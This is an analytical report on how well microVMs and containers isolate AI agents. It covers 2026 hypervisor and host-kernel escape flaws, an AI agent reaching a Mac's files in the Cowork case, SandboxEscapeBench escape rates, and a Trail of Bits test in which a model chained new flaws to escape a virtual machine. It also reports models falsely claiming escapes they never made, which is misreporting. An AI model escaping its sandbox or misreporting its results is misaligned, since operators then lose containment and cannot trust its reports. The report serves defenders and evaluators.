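Firecracker offers two ways for a guest to configure its virtual devices. The default uses reserved memory addresses. The other, which is faster, imitates PCI, the connection that real computers use for disks and network cards. With the PCI option, a guest with root could make Firecracker write outside the intended memory by changing the settings of a device's queue after the device had started. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), this could crash the VMM or potentially run code on the host, but running code would also require something else, such as a custom guest kernel or a particular snapshot configuration. The entry in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, is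 worded just as cautiously. AWS said that none of its services were affected, and that operators who couldn't upgrade could go back to the slower default.

Rust prevents most errors of this kind, but a VMM has to read and write the guest's memory directly, and programmers can switch off Rust's checks for code that does this. The self-hosted version of e2b that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined used Firecracker 1.14.1, an affected version, by default. The flaw matters there only if the operator has enabled PCI. An attacker who exploited it would then control a process that has every Linux capability.

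CVE-2026-1386, the jailer flaw, is harder to call an escape, because the attacker needs access to the jailer's folder on the host, which a program inside the guest normally doesn't have. The jailer starts with root's privileges and writes to that folder, so someone who can put a symbolic link there can make it overwrite a file elsewhere. Runc has repeatedly had the same problem. AWS describes the jailer as a second line of defence in case someone has already got out of the microVM, and this flaw weakened that defence. Andronchik and Lokhmakov still count it among Firecracker's escapes.

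Cloud Hypervisor's CVE-2026-45782 is the most worrying of the VMM flaws because it affects the default configuration. The virtual disk handles requests asynchronously, so the VMM passes a request to the host's kernel and does other work while it waits for the answer. A use-after-free in that code let a guest corrupt the VMM's memory. According to the project's advisory, an attacker can use this to escape fully from guest to host. Demi Marie of Qubes OS reported the flaw, and an engineer at Meta fixed it.

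Nobody has published a working escape through any of the three. Andronchik and Lokhmakov label the PCI and disk flaws as potential escapes because the rest of the attack hasn't been built around the memory error. An attacker would still have to find the VMM's code, which the operating system places at a random address in memory, and then get the VMM to run pieces of that code in a useful order. This can take a lot of work, but it is unwise to assume that a potential escape is an unlikely one. Cybernews reports that human reviewers had thought the stray write in CVE-2026-72018 too weak to matter.

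### PwnEscape, a flaw in the host's network code

Vercel, a cloud development company, runs each customer's sandbox in its own Firecracker microVM, with a container inside. Vercel regards the microVM as the security boundary, according to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*. In August 2026 it offered researchers money to break that boundary. Paulos Yibelo of the security company pwn.ai partly succeeded, using a flaw he named PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999).

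The flaw was in the host kernel's networking code, which processes a guest's packet after the VMM writes it to the tap device, and not in Firecracker or KVM. A packet has a checksum, a number that shows whether its contents arrived intact. To save time, a guest can leave the checksum for the host to calculate and tell it where in the packet to write the result. The host checked the packet's header before writing the checksum but didn't make sure that the position was outside the header, so a guest could make it overwrite the header's length after the check. The kernel then read past the end of the packet and sent 32 bytes of neighbouring host memory along with it.

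In the first account, Yibelo demonstrated the leak and claimed that the team had also made controlled 64-byte writes to the host kernel's memory, according to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*. iTnews reports that a follow-up exploit combined reads and writes to take over the Firecracker process and run a function as root.

Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that the researchers leaked host memory on Vercel's production servers but took over a host only on their own lab machines. Their tests also crashed one server together with its virtual machines. Cybernews' *Massive zero-day*, written before the details were public, made the attack sound like a complete takeover of a production system because it quoted a bounty notice that covered escape to the host and access to other customers' data. There are no confirmed reports of anyone using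 the flaw in an attack.

Sources disagree about what privileges the attacker needs in the guest. The Linux kernel's CVE team scored the flaw 9.3, while Red Hat, Amazon and SUSE scored it 8.8 because they assume the attacker needs some privileges there. Clubic reports that the attack requires high privileges, while Cybernews reports that it requires none. An agent with root in its sandbox would have enough privileges in any of these cases.

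AWS said in its October 15 bulletin that EC2, Lambda and Fargate were unaffected and that customers didn't need to act. Lambda, its functions service, runs on Firecracker, so the choice of VMM doesn't decide whether a host is exposed. Vercel was still exposed because it rents whole physical servers from EC2 and runs its own KVM on them. Anyone with this setup has to patch the host's kernel and restart the host, because the flaw can't be fixed from inside a guest. The hosting company Hetzner used a packet filter in the meantime.

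Gerke's *Kritische Sicherheitslücke im Linux-Kernel* traces the flaw to Linux 2.6.27, from 2008. The patch rejects packets whose checksum position lies inside the IPv4 header, and Desde Linux's *PwnEscape* reports that the patch adds this test in five places. Michael Tsirkin, the developer responsible, calls the patch an additional safeguard and plans a fuller check of the information that arrives with each packet. Until that check is in place, a related mistake elsewhere in the networking code could expose hosts again.

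### Would the jailer have held?

Yibelo ran Firecracker directly as root, without its jailer. Firecracker's developers don't intend people to run it this way in production, so the demonstration left out a defence that a careful operator would have.

The published exploit would have achieved much less if Firecracker had been run with the jailer. Its last step ran a function inside the Firecracker process, and that function had root's rights only because the process was running as root. In a jail, the function would have run under an ordinary account with access to a nearly empty filesystem.

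But by then the attacker could already read the host kernel's memory and change parts of it. The jail's restrictions, like a container's, are records in that memory, so an attacker who can write to those records can remove the restrictions before taking over the process. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several layers because they all depend on the same thing.

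It is uncertain whether PwnEscape allows this in practice. The writes that Yibelo first described were limited to selected places and needed careful preparation of the kernel's memory, and nobody has published an attack on a jailed Firecracker. The jailer would probably have made the attack slower and less reliable, but operators shouldn't count the jailer as an independent barrier against flaws in the host's kernel.

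The jailer is a much better barrier against flaws in the VMM, such as the PCI flaw, because they leave the attacker inside the jail. It doesn't contain Januscape, Zapscape or ITScape, because they run the attacker's code in the host's kernel from the start.

### When a flaw in the host's kernel reaches a guest

A flaw in the host's kernel can lead to an escape from a microVM even if the VMM has no bug. PwnEscape is a clear example, since Firecracker was working correctly when it passed on the packet. The three KVM flaws are also examples, because KVM is part of the host's kernel. These cases contradict Andronchik and Lokhmakov's May 2026 preprint, in which they wrote that such an escape also requires a bug in the VMM.

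A guest can exploit a flaw in any kernel code that the host runs on the guest's input. This includes KVM and the code that handles the guest's network packets. It also includes vhost, if the operator has moved the handling of device queues into the kernel. Most of the host kernel, including the encryption sockets behind Copy Fail, is not exposed in this way.

CNews' *Где остановится атака* draws a similar lesson and compares KVM with Xen, a hypervisor that starts before any operating system does. The Linux system that manages the machine runs on Xen as a virtual machine, with fewer rights than Xen itself. An operator can move device drivers into further virtual machines, so a flaw in one driver is less likely to give an attacker control of the whole host. The article favours Xen but acknowledges that the Xen project regularly publishes vulnerabilities of its own and that this extra separation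 isn't automatic in every configuration. On a KVM host, the networking code has no equivalent separation and runs with the full privileges of the kernel.

gVisor's position is different again. The Sentry builds the packets, so an attacker would presumably have to take over the Sentry before they could supply a false checksum position. None of the published accounts of PwnEscape reports a test of this.

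### Claude Cowork and the shared disk

Claude Cowork is an Anthropic agent that works on a user's files. On a Mac, it ran in a Linux virtual machine, under a non-root account and a seccomp filter, with access to the folders the user had connected. In July 2026, the company Accomplish AI reported that the agent could read and write files all over the Mac.

Oren Yomtov of Accomplish told The Hacker News that the application had mounted the Mac's entire filesystem in the virtual machine with write access. Only root in the guest could see it. The researchers had the agent become root by exploiting CVE-2026-46331, a flaw in the Linux code that edits network packets. Ordinary users could reach that code because the guest let them create namespaces. As root, the agent could open any file on the Mac that the logged-in user could, including SSH keys and passwords for cloud services.

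Apple's hypervisor worked as intended throughout. The flaw was in the guest's kernel, and in a microVM that shared nothing with its host, exploiting it would have given the attacker control of only the guest. In Cowork, only that kernel separated the agent from the Mac's files, so the virtual machine protected those files about as well as a container would have.

Anthropic closed the report as informative and did not issue a fix. According to The Hacker News, the latest version runs the agent in the cloud by default, where it can't reach the Mac, but people who choose to run it locally are still exposed. The same article cites Accomplish's figure of about 500,000 Mac users affected before a patch, which is hard to reconcile with the absence of a fix.

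Yomtov argues that patching the guest can't solve the problem, because the same part of Linux regularly produces flaws of this kind and a new one would make the attack work again. He is probably right that another will appear. The better remedies limit what an attacker can do after becoming root. Accomplish recommends sharing only the connected folders, or at least making the rest read-only. It also advises turning off namespaces for ordinary users in the guest and preventing the kernel from loading modules automatically, which would make it harder to become root.

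### What each report demonstrated

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | Public demonstration | Fix or workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Januscape, CVE-2026-53359 | Root in the guest; nested virtualization | Host crash; Kim claims root on the host | Linux 6.12.95, 6.18.38 or 7.1.3; or nesting off |
| Zapscape, CVE-2026-64561 | The same, with an extra condition on Intel | Root on an emulated AMD host | Kernel patch of July 2026; or nesting off |
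| ITScape, CVE-2026-46316 | Root in the guest; an ARM host | Root on an emulated ARM host, with help from a host program | Kernel patch of June 2026 |
| Firecracker PCI, CVE-2026-5747 | Root in the guest; PCI enabled; further conditions to run code | No escape | Firecracker 1.14.4 or 1.15.1; or PCI off |
| Firecracker jailer, CVE-2026-1386 | Access to the jailer's folder on the host | No escape from a guest | Firecracker 1.13.2 or 1.14.1; or a restricted folder |
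| Cloud Hypervisor disk, CVE-2026-45782 | Control of requests to the default disk device | No escape | Patched Cloud Hypervisor |
| PwnEscape, CVE-2026-99999 | Control of packet details; virtio networking through the host's kernel | Memory leak in production; root on a lab host without the jailer | Linux 6.12.113, 6.18.57 or 7.2.11 |
| Claude Cowork | Root in the guest | Reading and writing the Mac's files | Share only the connected folders |

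Most of the escapes in the table require root in the guest. If the operator withholds root, the attacker must first gain it through a flaw in the guest's kernel, and Kim suggests Dirty Frag as one such flaw. Patching the guest's kernel therefore has some value, even though that kernel isn't the main boundary. But an agent that has to install system packages will often need root anyway.

### What a count of CVEs can tell

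Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted the escape-class vulnerabilities published for each sandbox engine in the 24 months to 20 May 2026.

| Engine | Escape-class CVEs | What they were |
|---|---|---|
| runc | 4 | The three escapes of November 2025 and one limited filesystem flaw |
| Firecracker | 2 | The PCI flaw (potential) and the jailer flaw |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 1 | The disk flaw (potential) |
| gVisor | 0 | It had two leaks of host information and one flaw confined to the sandbox |
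| libkrun | Unmeasured | No published CVE of any kind |

The order is what one would expect from the designs, but the numbers are too small to support a strong conclusion. Firecracker's count drops to one if the jailer flaw isn't considered an escape from a guest. Other counts would rise if reading something outside the boundary were considered an escape rather than a leak. One of gVisor's leaks exposed the local network address and an identifier that lasts until the next restart, and Cloud Hypervisor had a leak through a disk format in which one image can specify another file as the source of its contents.

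The largest omission is the host's kernel. Andronchik and Lokhmakov list its CVEs separately, about 3,500 in the same period, and don't assign them to engines. Januscape, Zapscape, ITScape and PwnEscape all came after the period ended, but even within it they would have counted as kernel flaws and left Firecracker's score unchanged. The omission understates the risk of containers much more than that of virtual machines, because containers expose more of the kernel.

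libkrun, the engine behind microsandbox, shows why a score of zero is not evidence of safety. Perhaps it has no serious bugs, though that would be remarkable for any large program. Perhaps its developers fixed some without requesting a CVE. Andronchik and Lokhmakov think it most likely that few people have looked. They found no academic study of libkrun and no fuzzer for it in the project itself (a fuzzer is a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs in search of crashes). They therefore left it out of the ranking.

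Cloud Hypervisor had no published escape-class vulnerability until 14 May 2026, but its faulty disk code was no safer before then. The flaw behind Januscape went unnoticed for about 16 years and the one behind PwnEscape for 18. A hypervisor can also be thought never to have had an escape because nobody checked the list of past vulnerabilities. The preprint calls two 2026 flaws Firecracker's first of the escape class, yet elsewhere it lists an older one, a potential escape through a buffer overflow in vsock.

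A high CVE count can likewise mean that people are searching hard for vulnerabilities. A review like the one that followed the three runc escapes tends to raise the count by uncovering more of them, and to leave the software safer.

### Leaks through the processor

A guest can also learn another guest's secrets without escaping, through a side channel in the processor they share. Processors save time by running instructions before determining whether they are needed, and this speculative execution can leave traces of one program's data that another program can detect. These leaks can exist even when the hypervisor has no bugs. Ubuntu's *USN-8595-2* (2026) describes some AMD processors that failed to clear data from their floating-point division unit, and some Zen 2 processors that failed to isolate a shared cache of decoded instructions. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite two studies of such leaks.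 Weissman and colleagues tested speculative-execution attacks on Firecracker, and Dipta and colleagues used changes in processor frequency to recognise activity in several kinds of sandbox, including Docker, gVisor and Firecracker. Updates to the kernel and to the processor's own software close many of the known leaks, and giving each customer a separate host removes the shared processor.

### How much stronger the boundary is, and with which settings

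Virtual machines look considerably stronger than containers against flaws in the host's kernel. Of the thousands of kernel flaws published in the past two years, only a handful are known to be reachable from a guest. Nobody can turn this into a ratio, because nobody has sorted the flaws by whether a guest can reach them, and many would be useless to an attacker in either a container or a virtual machine.

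Demonstrated attacks also suggest that microVMs isolate code better than containers. Copy Fail worked from a default Docker container, and its exploit was public. The most serious attack anyone has shown against a microVM service in production leaked 32 bytes per packet. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because researchers had paid much less attention to KVM until recently, and they found four serious ways to attack it or the code around it within a few months of looking.

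A host's exposure depends heavily on its settings. Of the eight cases in the table of demonstrations, only PwnEscape would have worked against a Firecracker host on an Intel or AMD processor with nested virtualization off, the default device transport, the jailer in use, its folder restricted, and no host files shared. On an ARM host with the same settings, ITScape would have worked too. A host using the same hypervisor, but with nested virtualization on, PCI enabled, the VMM running as root, and the host's disk mounted in the guest, would have been open to most of the eight.

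A well-hardened container could also have withstood all five of the 2026 kernel flaws described earlier, so on this evidence careful configuration helps about as much as the choice of design. But to harden a container, the operator has to guess which kernel features will turn out to be dangerous and take them away from the agent. The settings on the Firecracker host barely restrict the agent, because it still has a complete Linux kernel to itself.

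MicroVMs are a large improvement for the coding service in the worked threat model, but as long as several customers' microVMs share a host, the service can't meet the company's requirement that no single flaw in a kernel, VMM or proxy should expose another customer's data. PwnEscape was a single flaw in a shared host's kernel, and on Vercel's servers it leaked memory from outside the guest.

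## How well do AI agents break out of sandboxes?

Capable AI agents can carry out most published container escapes when told to. At least one model has also broken out of a virtual machine, partly by exploiting previously unreported flaws. It is much harder to test how often agents would try to escape during ordinary work.

### How SandboxEscapeBench works

The most systematic measurements for containers come from SandboxEscapeBench (Marchand et al.), which AISI and a researcher at the University of Oxford released in March 2026 and revised for the machine learning conference ICML. It has 18 tasks, each built around a deliberate weakness. Four of the weaknesses are in the orchestration layer (Kubernetes and the software around it), eight are in the container runtime and its settings, and six are in the kernel. All of them have published exploits, and the newest CVE included dates from 2024.

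The researchers needed a test in which a successful escape would do no harm. They put each container inside a virtual machine and treated that machine as the host. A run goes like this:

1. The test software starts the virtual machine, saves a secret string (the "flag") in its filesystem, and starts the container.
2. The agent gets a shell in the container, usually as root, and a tool for submitting an answer. It knows that it has to escape and where the flag is, but not which weakness the container has.
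3. The agent runs commands until it submits the flag or uses up its budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.
4. The test software compares the answer with the flag.

The exact comparison matters because some models claim escapes that never happened. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 87% of its failed runs.

Each model attempted each task five times, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. One expert graded the 18 tasks from 1 to 5 by how hard they would be for a security professional. A grade 1 task should take under ten minutes, and a grade 5 task one to two hours. Two other experts graded the tasks independently. Each gave the same grade as the first expert on only 10 or 11 tasks, but their grades never differed from the first expert's by more than two.

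### What the first models could do

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each escaped in about half of their runs (49% for Opus 4.5). Both succeeded every time at grades 1 and 2, which are mostly misconfigurations. They each succeeded 40% of the time at grade 3, and the paper reports no successes at grades 4 and 5. Smaller models did much worse. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, escaped in 18% of its runs.

Many runs cost about a dollar. Average success across all tasks rose by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in the token budget, but a single task can go from impossible to easy quite suddenly.

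GPT-5's 40% success rate on the seven grade 3 tasks is an average of very different results. It solved two tasks in all five runs, another in four of the five, and the other four in none. An attacker therefore can't expect five attempts to succeed 92% of the time, as they would if every attempt had a 40% chance. Retrying would have added little on the first three tasks and perhaps nothing on the other four. But five runs are too few to call a task impossible. With no success in five, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends to 43%.

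When told which weakness to look for, Opus 4.5 succeeded about twice as often on hard tasks, while GPT-5's success rate hardly changed once it had a reasonable budget. Much of the difficulty for Opus 4.5 was therefore in finding the flaw.

During development, models escaped in four ways the designers had not intended. Two used default login details left in the virtual machine, and two used an easier kernel flaw than the one under test. The designers left these openings even though they were security specialists building a sandbox specifically to study escapes.

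### The revised results

Within two months, newer models had made the first results out of date. Marchand and colleagues tested the newer models with 100 million tokens per run, forty times the original budget. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model escaped.

| Model | Tokens per run | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
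| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 87 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 14 | 52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100 | 87 | 66 | 0 | 47 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 69 | 0 | 33 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 71 | 0 | 47 | 68 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 86 | 30 | 87 | 84 |

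These figures come from the revised paper's appendix, which doesn't quite match the main text. The paper gives Opus 4.5's overall rate as 49%, 52% and 56% in different places. The appendix also lists two escapes by Opus 4.5 on a grade 5 task, but the main text reports none at that grade.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once, so the public tasks can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. Some of the improvement since Opus 4.5 may come from the larger budget of 100 million tokens, which the older models never had.

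AI models can now solve complex kernel exploit tasks. Mythos Preview solved one of AISI's two grade 5 kernel tasks in all five runs and the other in three, and GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each solved both at least once. AISI's earlier summary of its first results, *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, reported that no model had solved the hardest tasks. Others took this to mean that kernel exploits were still beyond AI. Edera's *Container Escape Benchmark*, for example, describes complex kernel exploits as the only scenarios where models consistently fail. The general claim about kernel exploits was never true, since GPT-5 had already solved an easier kernel task every time.

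Grade 4 was harder for the models than grade 5. Both grade 4 tasks involve Kubernetes, and only Mythos Preview solved either of them, in three runs out of ten. The time a task would take a person is evidently a poor guide to whether a model can do it.

The longer runs also produced many crashes. In all 14 of its failures, Mythos Preview had crashed the sandbox and could no longer run commands. The same happened in 47% to 65% of the failures of the other three new models in the table. Usually only the container or the software around it stopped working, but in 18 of the 75 crashed runs the whole virtual machine did. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in a real deployment it would attract attention and end the attack. This is reasonable for measuring escapes, but a kernel crash on a shared host also stops every other customer's work.

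Marchand and colleagues have also changed their advice. Edera quotes an earlier version of their paper as calling up-to-date, correctly configured container runtimes appropriate isolation for current models. The researchers now advise developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum, with a container inside it to remove unneeded privileges.

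### What the benchmark leaves out

All 18 containers had a known weakness, so a score of 84% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview could escape from 84% of the containers in use. An operator who patches promptly and avoids dangerous settings would close every intended route in the public tasks. The benchmark excludes unknown flaws, escapes from hypervisors, leaks through the processor, and attempts to persuade staff.

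The agents also benefited from being unmonitored and having no reason to avoid detection or hurry. A real attacker who acted as conspicuously might be caught before finishing.

Models can also solve published tasks from memory. One of the unintended escapes relied on a login key that the model already knew, along with the web address where the key was published. Models have presumably also read many of the exploits for the 18 weaknesses. AISI keeps a private set of tasks, which should reduce this problem. The security company Irregular goes further by testing models on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, according to its *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

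In one respect, the benchmark probably understates what a determined attacker could do, because its agents were simple programs with no web search and no memory between attempts. Marchand and colleagues expect better-equipped agents to score higher.

### Edera's rerun against its own product

Edera sells a system that runs each container in its own virtual machine on the Xen hypervisor. It reports that its product blocks 16 of the 18 scenarios, mitigates one, and fails at one, in which the operator has mounted the host's filesystem in the sandbox. Edera tested 14 scenarios on a live cluster and judged the other four from the design, because they need a kernel version or component that its product doesn't contain.

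Edera was testing its own product, and its headline of "zero escapes" leaves out the mounted filesystem. Edera also claims in the headline that language models escaped from Docker 18 times, but 18 is the number of scenarios that can succeed against Docker. The models it cites succeeded in about half of their runs. Edera's own staff appear to have tried the known techniques. If so, the test measures how well the product resists those techniques, not how well it resists an agent that chooses its own.

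Some of the blocked attacks are also weak evidence about the hypervisor, because Edera's default guest kernel is too new to have the old flaws. A Docker host with an equally new kernel would block those attacks too. The tests with dangerous settings are more informative. Even when Edera gave a workload every capability, the workload could change only its own guest's kernel settings.

Edera then gave Claude Opus 4.6 root in one of these sandboxes and documentation of the product's architecture, and told it to break out. The only rule was that no host folders would be mounted. Staff answered the model's questions. It worked for days, examined how a Xen guest communicates with the host, and failed to escape. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one model, and Mythos Preview clearly outperforms that model on the benchmark.

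### An agent that escaped from a virtual machine

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), published in August by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a test in which a researcher asked GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model to which the company had preview access, to escape from a QEMU virtual machine on a Linux computer. Each time the model escaped, the researcher made the host harder to attack.

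| State of the host | What the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Debian 12, not fully updated | Januscape | The host locked up |
| Debian 12 with all its updates | A known flaw in a networking library, and a bug whose fix had never received a CVE | Escape |
| QEMU and the library rebuilt from the latest source | Three unreported flaws in QEMU, KVM and the library, and one KVM flaw that Debian had not yet fixed | Escape |
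| Firecracker in place of QEMU | Linux kernel flaws that developers had already fixed upstream | The host locked up; no escape |

Trail of Bits also counts the first row as an escape, arguing that the agent would have perfected its exploit with more work. A stricter count would exclude it, leaving two. In the last escape, the agent spent about 12 hours searching the source code, gave up on several approaches, and combined four flaws into an attack that worked reliably. The researcher set the goal, gave little guidance after that, and mainly restarted the computer whenever the agent crashed it.

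Those restarts helped the agent a lot. A cloud provider whose host kept crashing would presumably investigate before letting the same guest try again. The agent also ran on the host and logged in to the virtual machine from there, because the researcher expected the virtual machine to crash. That probably let the agent learn about the host more easily than it could have from inside. The researcher accepted the risk that the agent would cheat because a person could audit the final exploit. The host was a developer's own computer, with the kernel's protections against processor flaws turned off.

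The agent's failed approaches are useful to defenders. It found a known flaw in the host's printing service, but AppArmor blocked the service from accessing the files the agent needed. It also found a flaw in QEMU's graphics code but couldn't use it because the virtual machine had no display. It tried to read host memory through the processor and found the method too unreliable. Both KVM flaws in the successful attack involve shadow pages, so turning off nested virtualization would probably have prevented the agent from exploiting them.

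Firecracker resisted the agent better than QEMU did, which is consistent with its smaller attack surface. The researcher calls it a substantially harder target but thinks the agent might have escaped with more time. One person's experiment on one computer is too little to estimate an escape rate for either. It does show that an agent can find and combine new flaws in an ordinary virtual machine within a day, an ability SandboxEscapeBench was not designed to test.

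### How much of the discovery was the AI's work?

AI has also helped people find new flaws in the kernel and the software around it. Companies that sell AI security tools reported several of these cases, and they have a reason to emphasise how much the AI contributed.

Cybernews reports that XBOW's AI system handled most of the work on CVE-2026-72018, from choosing what to attack and reading the code to confirming the flaw and developing an exploit. It isn't clear which parts people did. The flaw was simple. NVD's *CVE-2026-72018 Detail* describes a function that copied data into shared memory without checking that it would fit. The mainframe hardware had always enforced that limit, but the software version didn't.

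People had a larger role in PwnEscape. iTnews reports that the researchers used GPT-5.6 Sol as the main reasoning engine in an experimental system called Omega-Pwn, and spent less than $700 on the model. According to Clubic, they found the flaw in three days, and people directed the investigation, checked the hypotheses and confirmed the results. The model cost was very low for finding a flaw that had been in Linux for 18 years, but it leaves out the researchers' time and skill, so not everyone could find such a flaw for that amount.

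CVE-2026-5747, the Firecracker PCI flaw, is only weak evidence of what AI agents can do, because it's unclear whether a model helped find it. AWS thanks Anthropic for reporting the flaw but doesn't mention a model, though Anthropic does use its models to look for vulnerabilities. The company has also been searching the Linux kernel. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-M8R2AWBV · torvalds/linux* records a memory flaw in Linux's file-sharing server that the company discovered on 14 February 2026 and reported two days later with a proof and a patch. The Anthropic reporter wrote the fix, which the kernel developers adopted within a week.

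The account with the least commercial motive comes from Lee Jia Jie, an intern at the Singapore security firm STAR Labs. He found CVE-2026-53264, a use-after-free in the Linux kernel's packet-scheduling code, during his first work on the kernel, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*. User namespaces give ordinary users access to this kind of code. In STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026), Lee writes that AI helped to find the bug, build a program that triggered it, and make the attack's timing more reliable, but that it was "still lacking in reasoning ability". By this account, AI let a beginner do work that used to take years of experience, though he still had to do much of the thinking himself.

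AI reviewers also miss vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Mythos examined the kernel code that contains Bad Epoll (CVE-2026-46242), a flaw that lets any local user become root. Mythos found a related flaw but missed Bad Epoll. Notebookcheck's *Bad Epoll* reports that a human researcher, Jaeyoung Chung, found it later. Defenders therefore can't assume code is safe just because a strong model has reviewed it.

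### Being able to escape and trying to

All of these tests told the agent or the researchers to find a way through. They measure ability. Inclination is how often an agent tries to escape when nobody has asked it to, and the chance that a particular job ends in an escape depends on both:

P(escape) = P(the agent tries) × P(it can reach an exploitable flaw) × P(it succeeds, given both)

SandboxEscapeBench measures how well an AI agent can escape when the sandbox has a flaw and the agent is willing to try. It plants a flaw in the sandbox and tries to ensure the agent's willingness by telling it that it is assisting an ethical security company and has permission to do whatever the challenge requires.

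Some models were reluctant to try to escape, which lowered their scores. GPT-5.2 escaped in 27% of its runs, against about half for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but reluctance is another possible explanation. Their appendix reports that GPT-5.2 used the language of refusal in about 46% of its runs, often asking for proof of authorisation, and that in 92% of its failures it stopped working before its tokens ran out. If reluctance is the main reason for its lower score, GPT-5.2 may be nearly as able as GPT-5, and an attacker who could persuade it to cooperate would get the higher success rate.

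Developers can also change a model's willingness without changing its skill. Willison quotes OpenAI's statement that the models in the July 2026 incident had reduced refusals on cyber tasks for the evaluation. Nobody had told those agents to break out, so the incident is evidence of inclination. However, they had been assigned to write exploits, so the incident doesn't show how often a coding agent asked to fix a bug would try to escape. SandboxEscapeBench doesn't measure this either, because it has no version in which the agent has an ordinary task and the option to escape.

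Such a rate would be hard to establish. The coding service in the worked threat model can tolerate about one escape in 36 million jobs. Suppose one job in a hundred runs on a host with a flaw the agent could exploit, and an agent that tries to escape succeeds 84% of the time, as Mythos Preview did on the benchmark. Then at most about one job in 300,000 can include an attempt. To show this with 95% confidence, the company would need roughly 900,000 realistic test runs with no attempts, and it would have to repeat them for each new model.

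Even a model that passed could still try to escape this service's sandbox, because a customer or whoever wrote a malicious document could get it to try. For jobs where this could happen, the company has to assume that the agent will try, and can reduce only the chance that a flaw is within reach and the chance that an attack on it succeeds.

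## How long does a known vulnerability stay open?

An agent can exploit a known flaw until the host runs the fixed code. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming available and a given host running it. During this gap, an attacker doesn't have to discover the flaw, because it is already public or soon will be.

### Five stages from fix to host

A fix for the Linux kernel normally goes through these stages:

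1. **Upstream commit.** The kernel's developers merge the change into the main version of Linux, where anyone can read it.
2. **Stable kernel.** Maintainers copy the change into the older versions they still support, which they call backporting.
3. **Distribution package.** Debian, Red Hat, Ubuntu and others build the fixed kernel, test it and publish it.
4. **Product version.** A product that ships its own kernel or host image has to adopt the fix and make a release.
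5. **Host reboot.** Installing a kernel only writes it to disk. The machine goes on running the old one until it restarts.

Januscape, the KVM flaw that needs nested virtualization, and PwnEscape, the flaw in the host's network code, went through these stages at different speeds.

| Stage (2026) | Januscape | PwnEscape |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Merged 19 June | Accepted 8 October, merged 14 October |
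| Stable kernels | 4 July | Linux 6.12.113, 6.18.57 and 7.2.11 |
| Disclosure | 6 July | 15 October |
| Distributions | Debian's current release on 5 July, others later | Amazon Linux, Debian, Proxmox and some Red Hat products by the end of October; SUSE and Ubuntu unfinished |

Debian published its Januscape fix one day before the disclosure, but Xakep reports that two older Debian releases were still vulnerable at that point and that SUSE was still testing most of its updates. AlmaLinux, Rocky Linux and Oracle Linux build on Red Hat's source code, so they had to wait for Red Hat's fix.

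The fourth stage can delay an operator even when the first three went well. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) warned that every current version of Talos Linux, the operating system on Cozystack's cluster hosts, still had a vulnerable kernel. The stable kernels had the fix, but Talos had not yet released an image that used one.

It can also be unclear how urgent a fix is. Arnold (2026), in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, wrote five days after disclosure that neither NVD nor the kernel's developers had published a severity score. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, calculated a score of 8.4, and Arnold had seen others publish scores from 7.8 to 9.3. If a company allows two days to fix critical flaws and a month for high-severity ones, its deadline would have depended on whose score it used.

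A host with a new package may still lack part of the fix. The security company SecureLayer7 warns that the Januscape fix relies on a second change with its own CVE, and that a distribution shipping only one of the two is not fully patched. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* recommends checking the distribution's tracker instead of relying on the main kernel's version number. A list of installed packages will show the fix even on a machine that has not restarted, so the reboot needs a separate check.

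Some fixes never get past the third stage. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Ubuntu had declined to fix the three runc escapes of November 2025 in the ordinary runc package for Ubuntu 24.04, with the note "backport too intrusive". Operators who got runc from Docker had the fix, but those who used Ubuntu's package could not get it by updating.

### What a public fix gives away

Linux developers work in public, so attackers can read a fix as soon as the distributions can. The Januscape fix was public for 17 days before the disclosure. It adds a single line, which the University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* explains in one sentence. A reader who knows KVM can infer from the added line that KVM used to reuse shadow pages with the wrong role. They would still have to work out how a guest could cause this and what it could do with the result, but they would know exactly where to look.

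The large number of kernel changes used to give some protection, because few people had time to check each one for a hidden security fix. AI models can check more of them than people can. In the Trail of Bits test, the agent locked up its Firecracker host using only flaws that developers had already fixed upstream.

A hint may be enough to find a vulnerability, even without the patch. According to Cybernews, Adel Ka of Perplexity AI claims to have used an AI assistant to rediscover PwnEscape in under two hours after seeing a screenshot of the bounty. The hint was one word, "VirtIO". Yibelo replied that rediscovering the bug had become much easier once it was discussed on public mailing lists. Turning the bug into a full escape would also take much more work. Still, two hours is far less than the two weeks or more that some distributions took to ship the fix.

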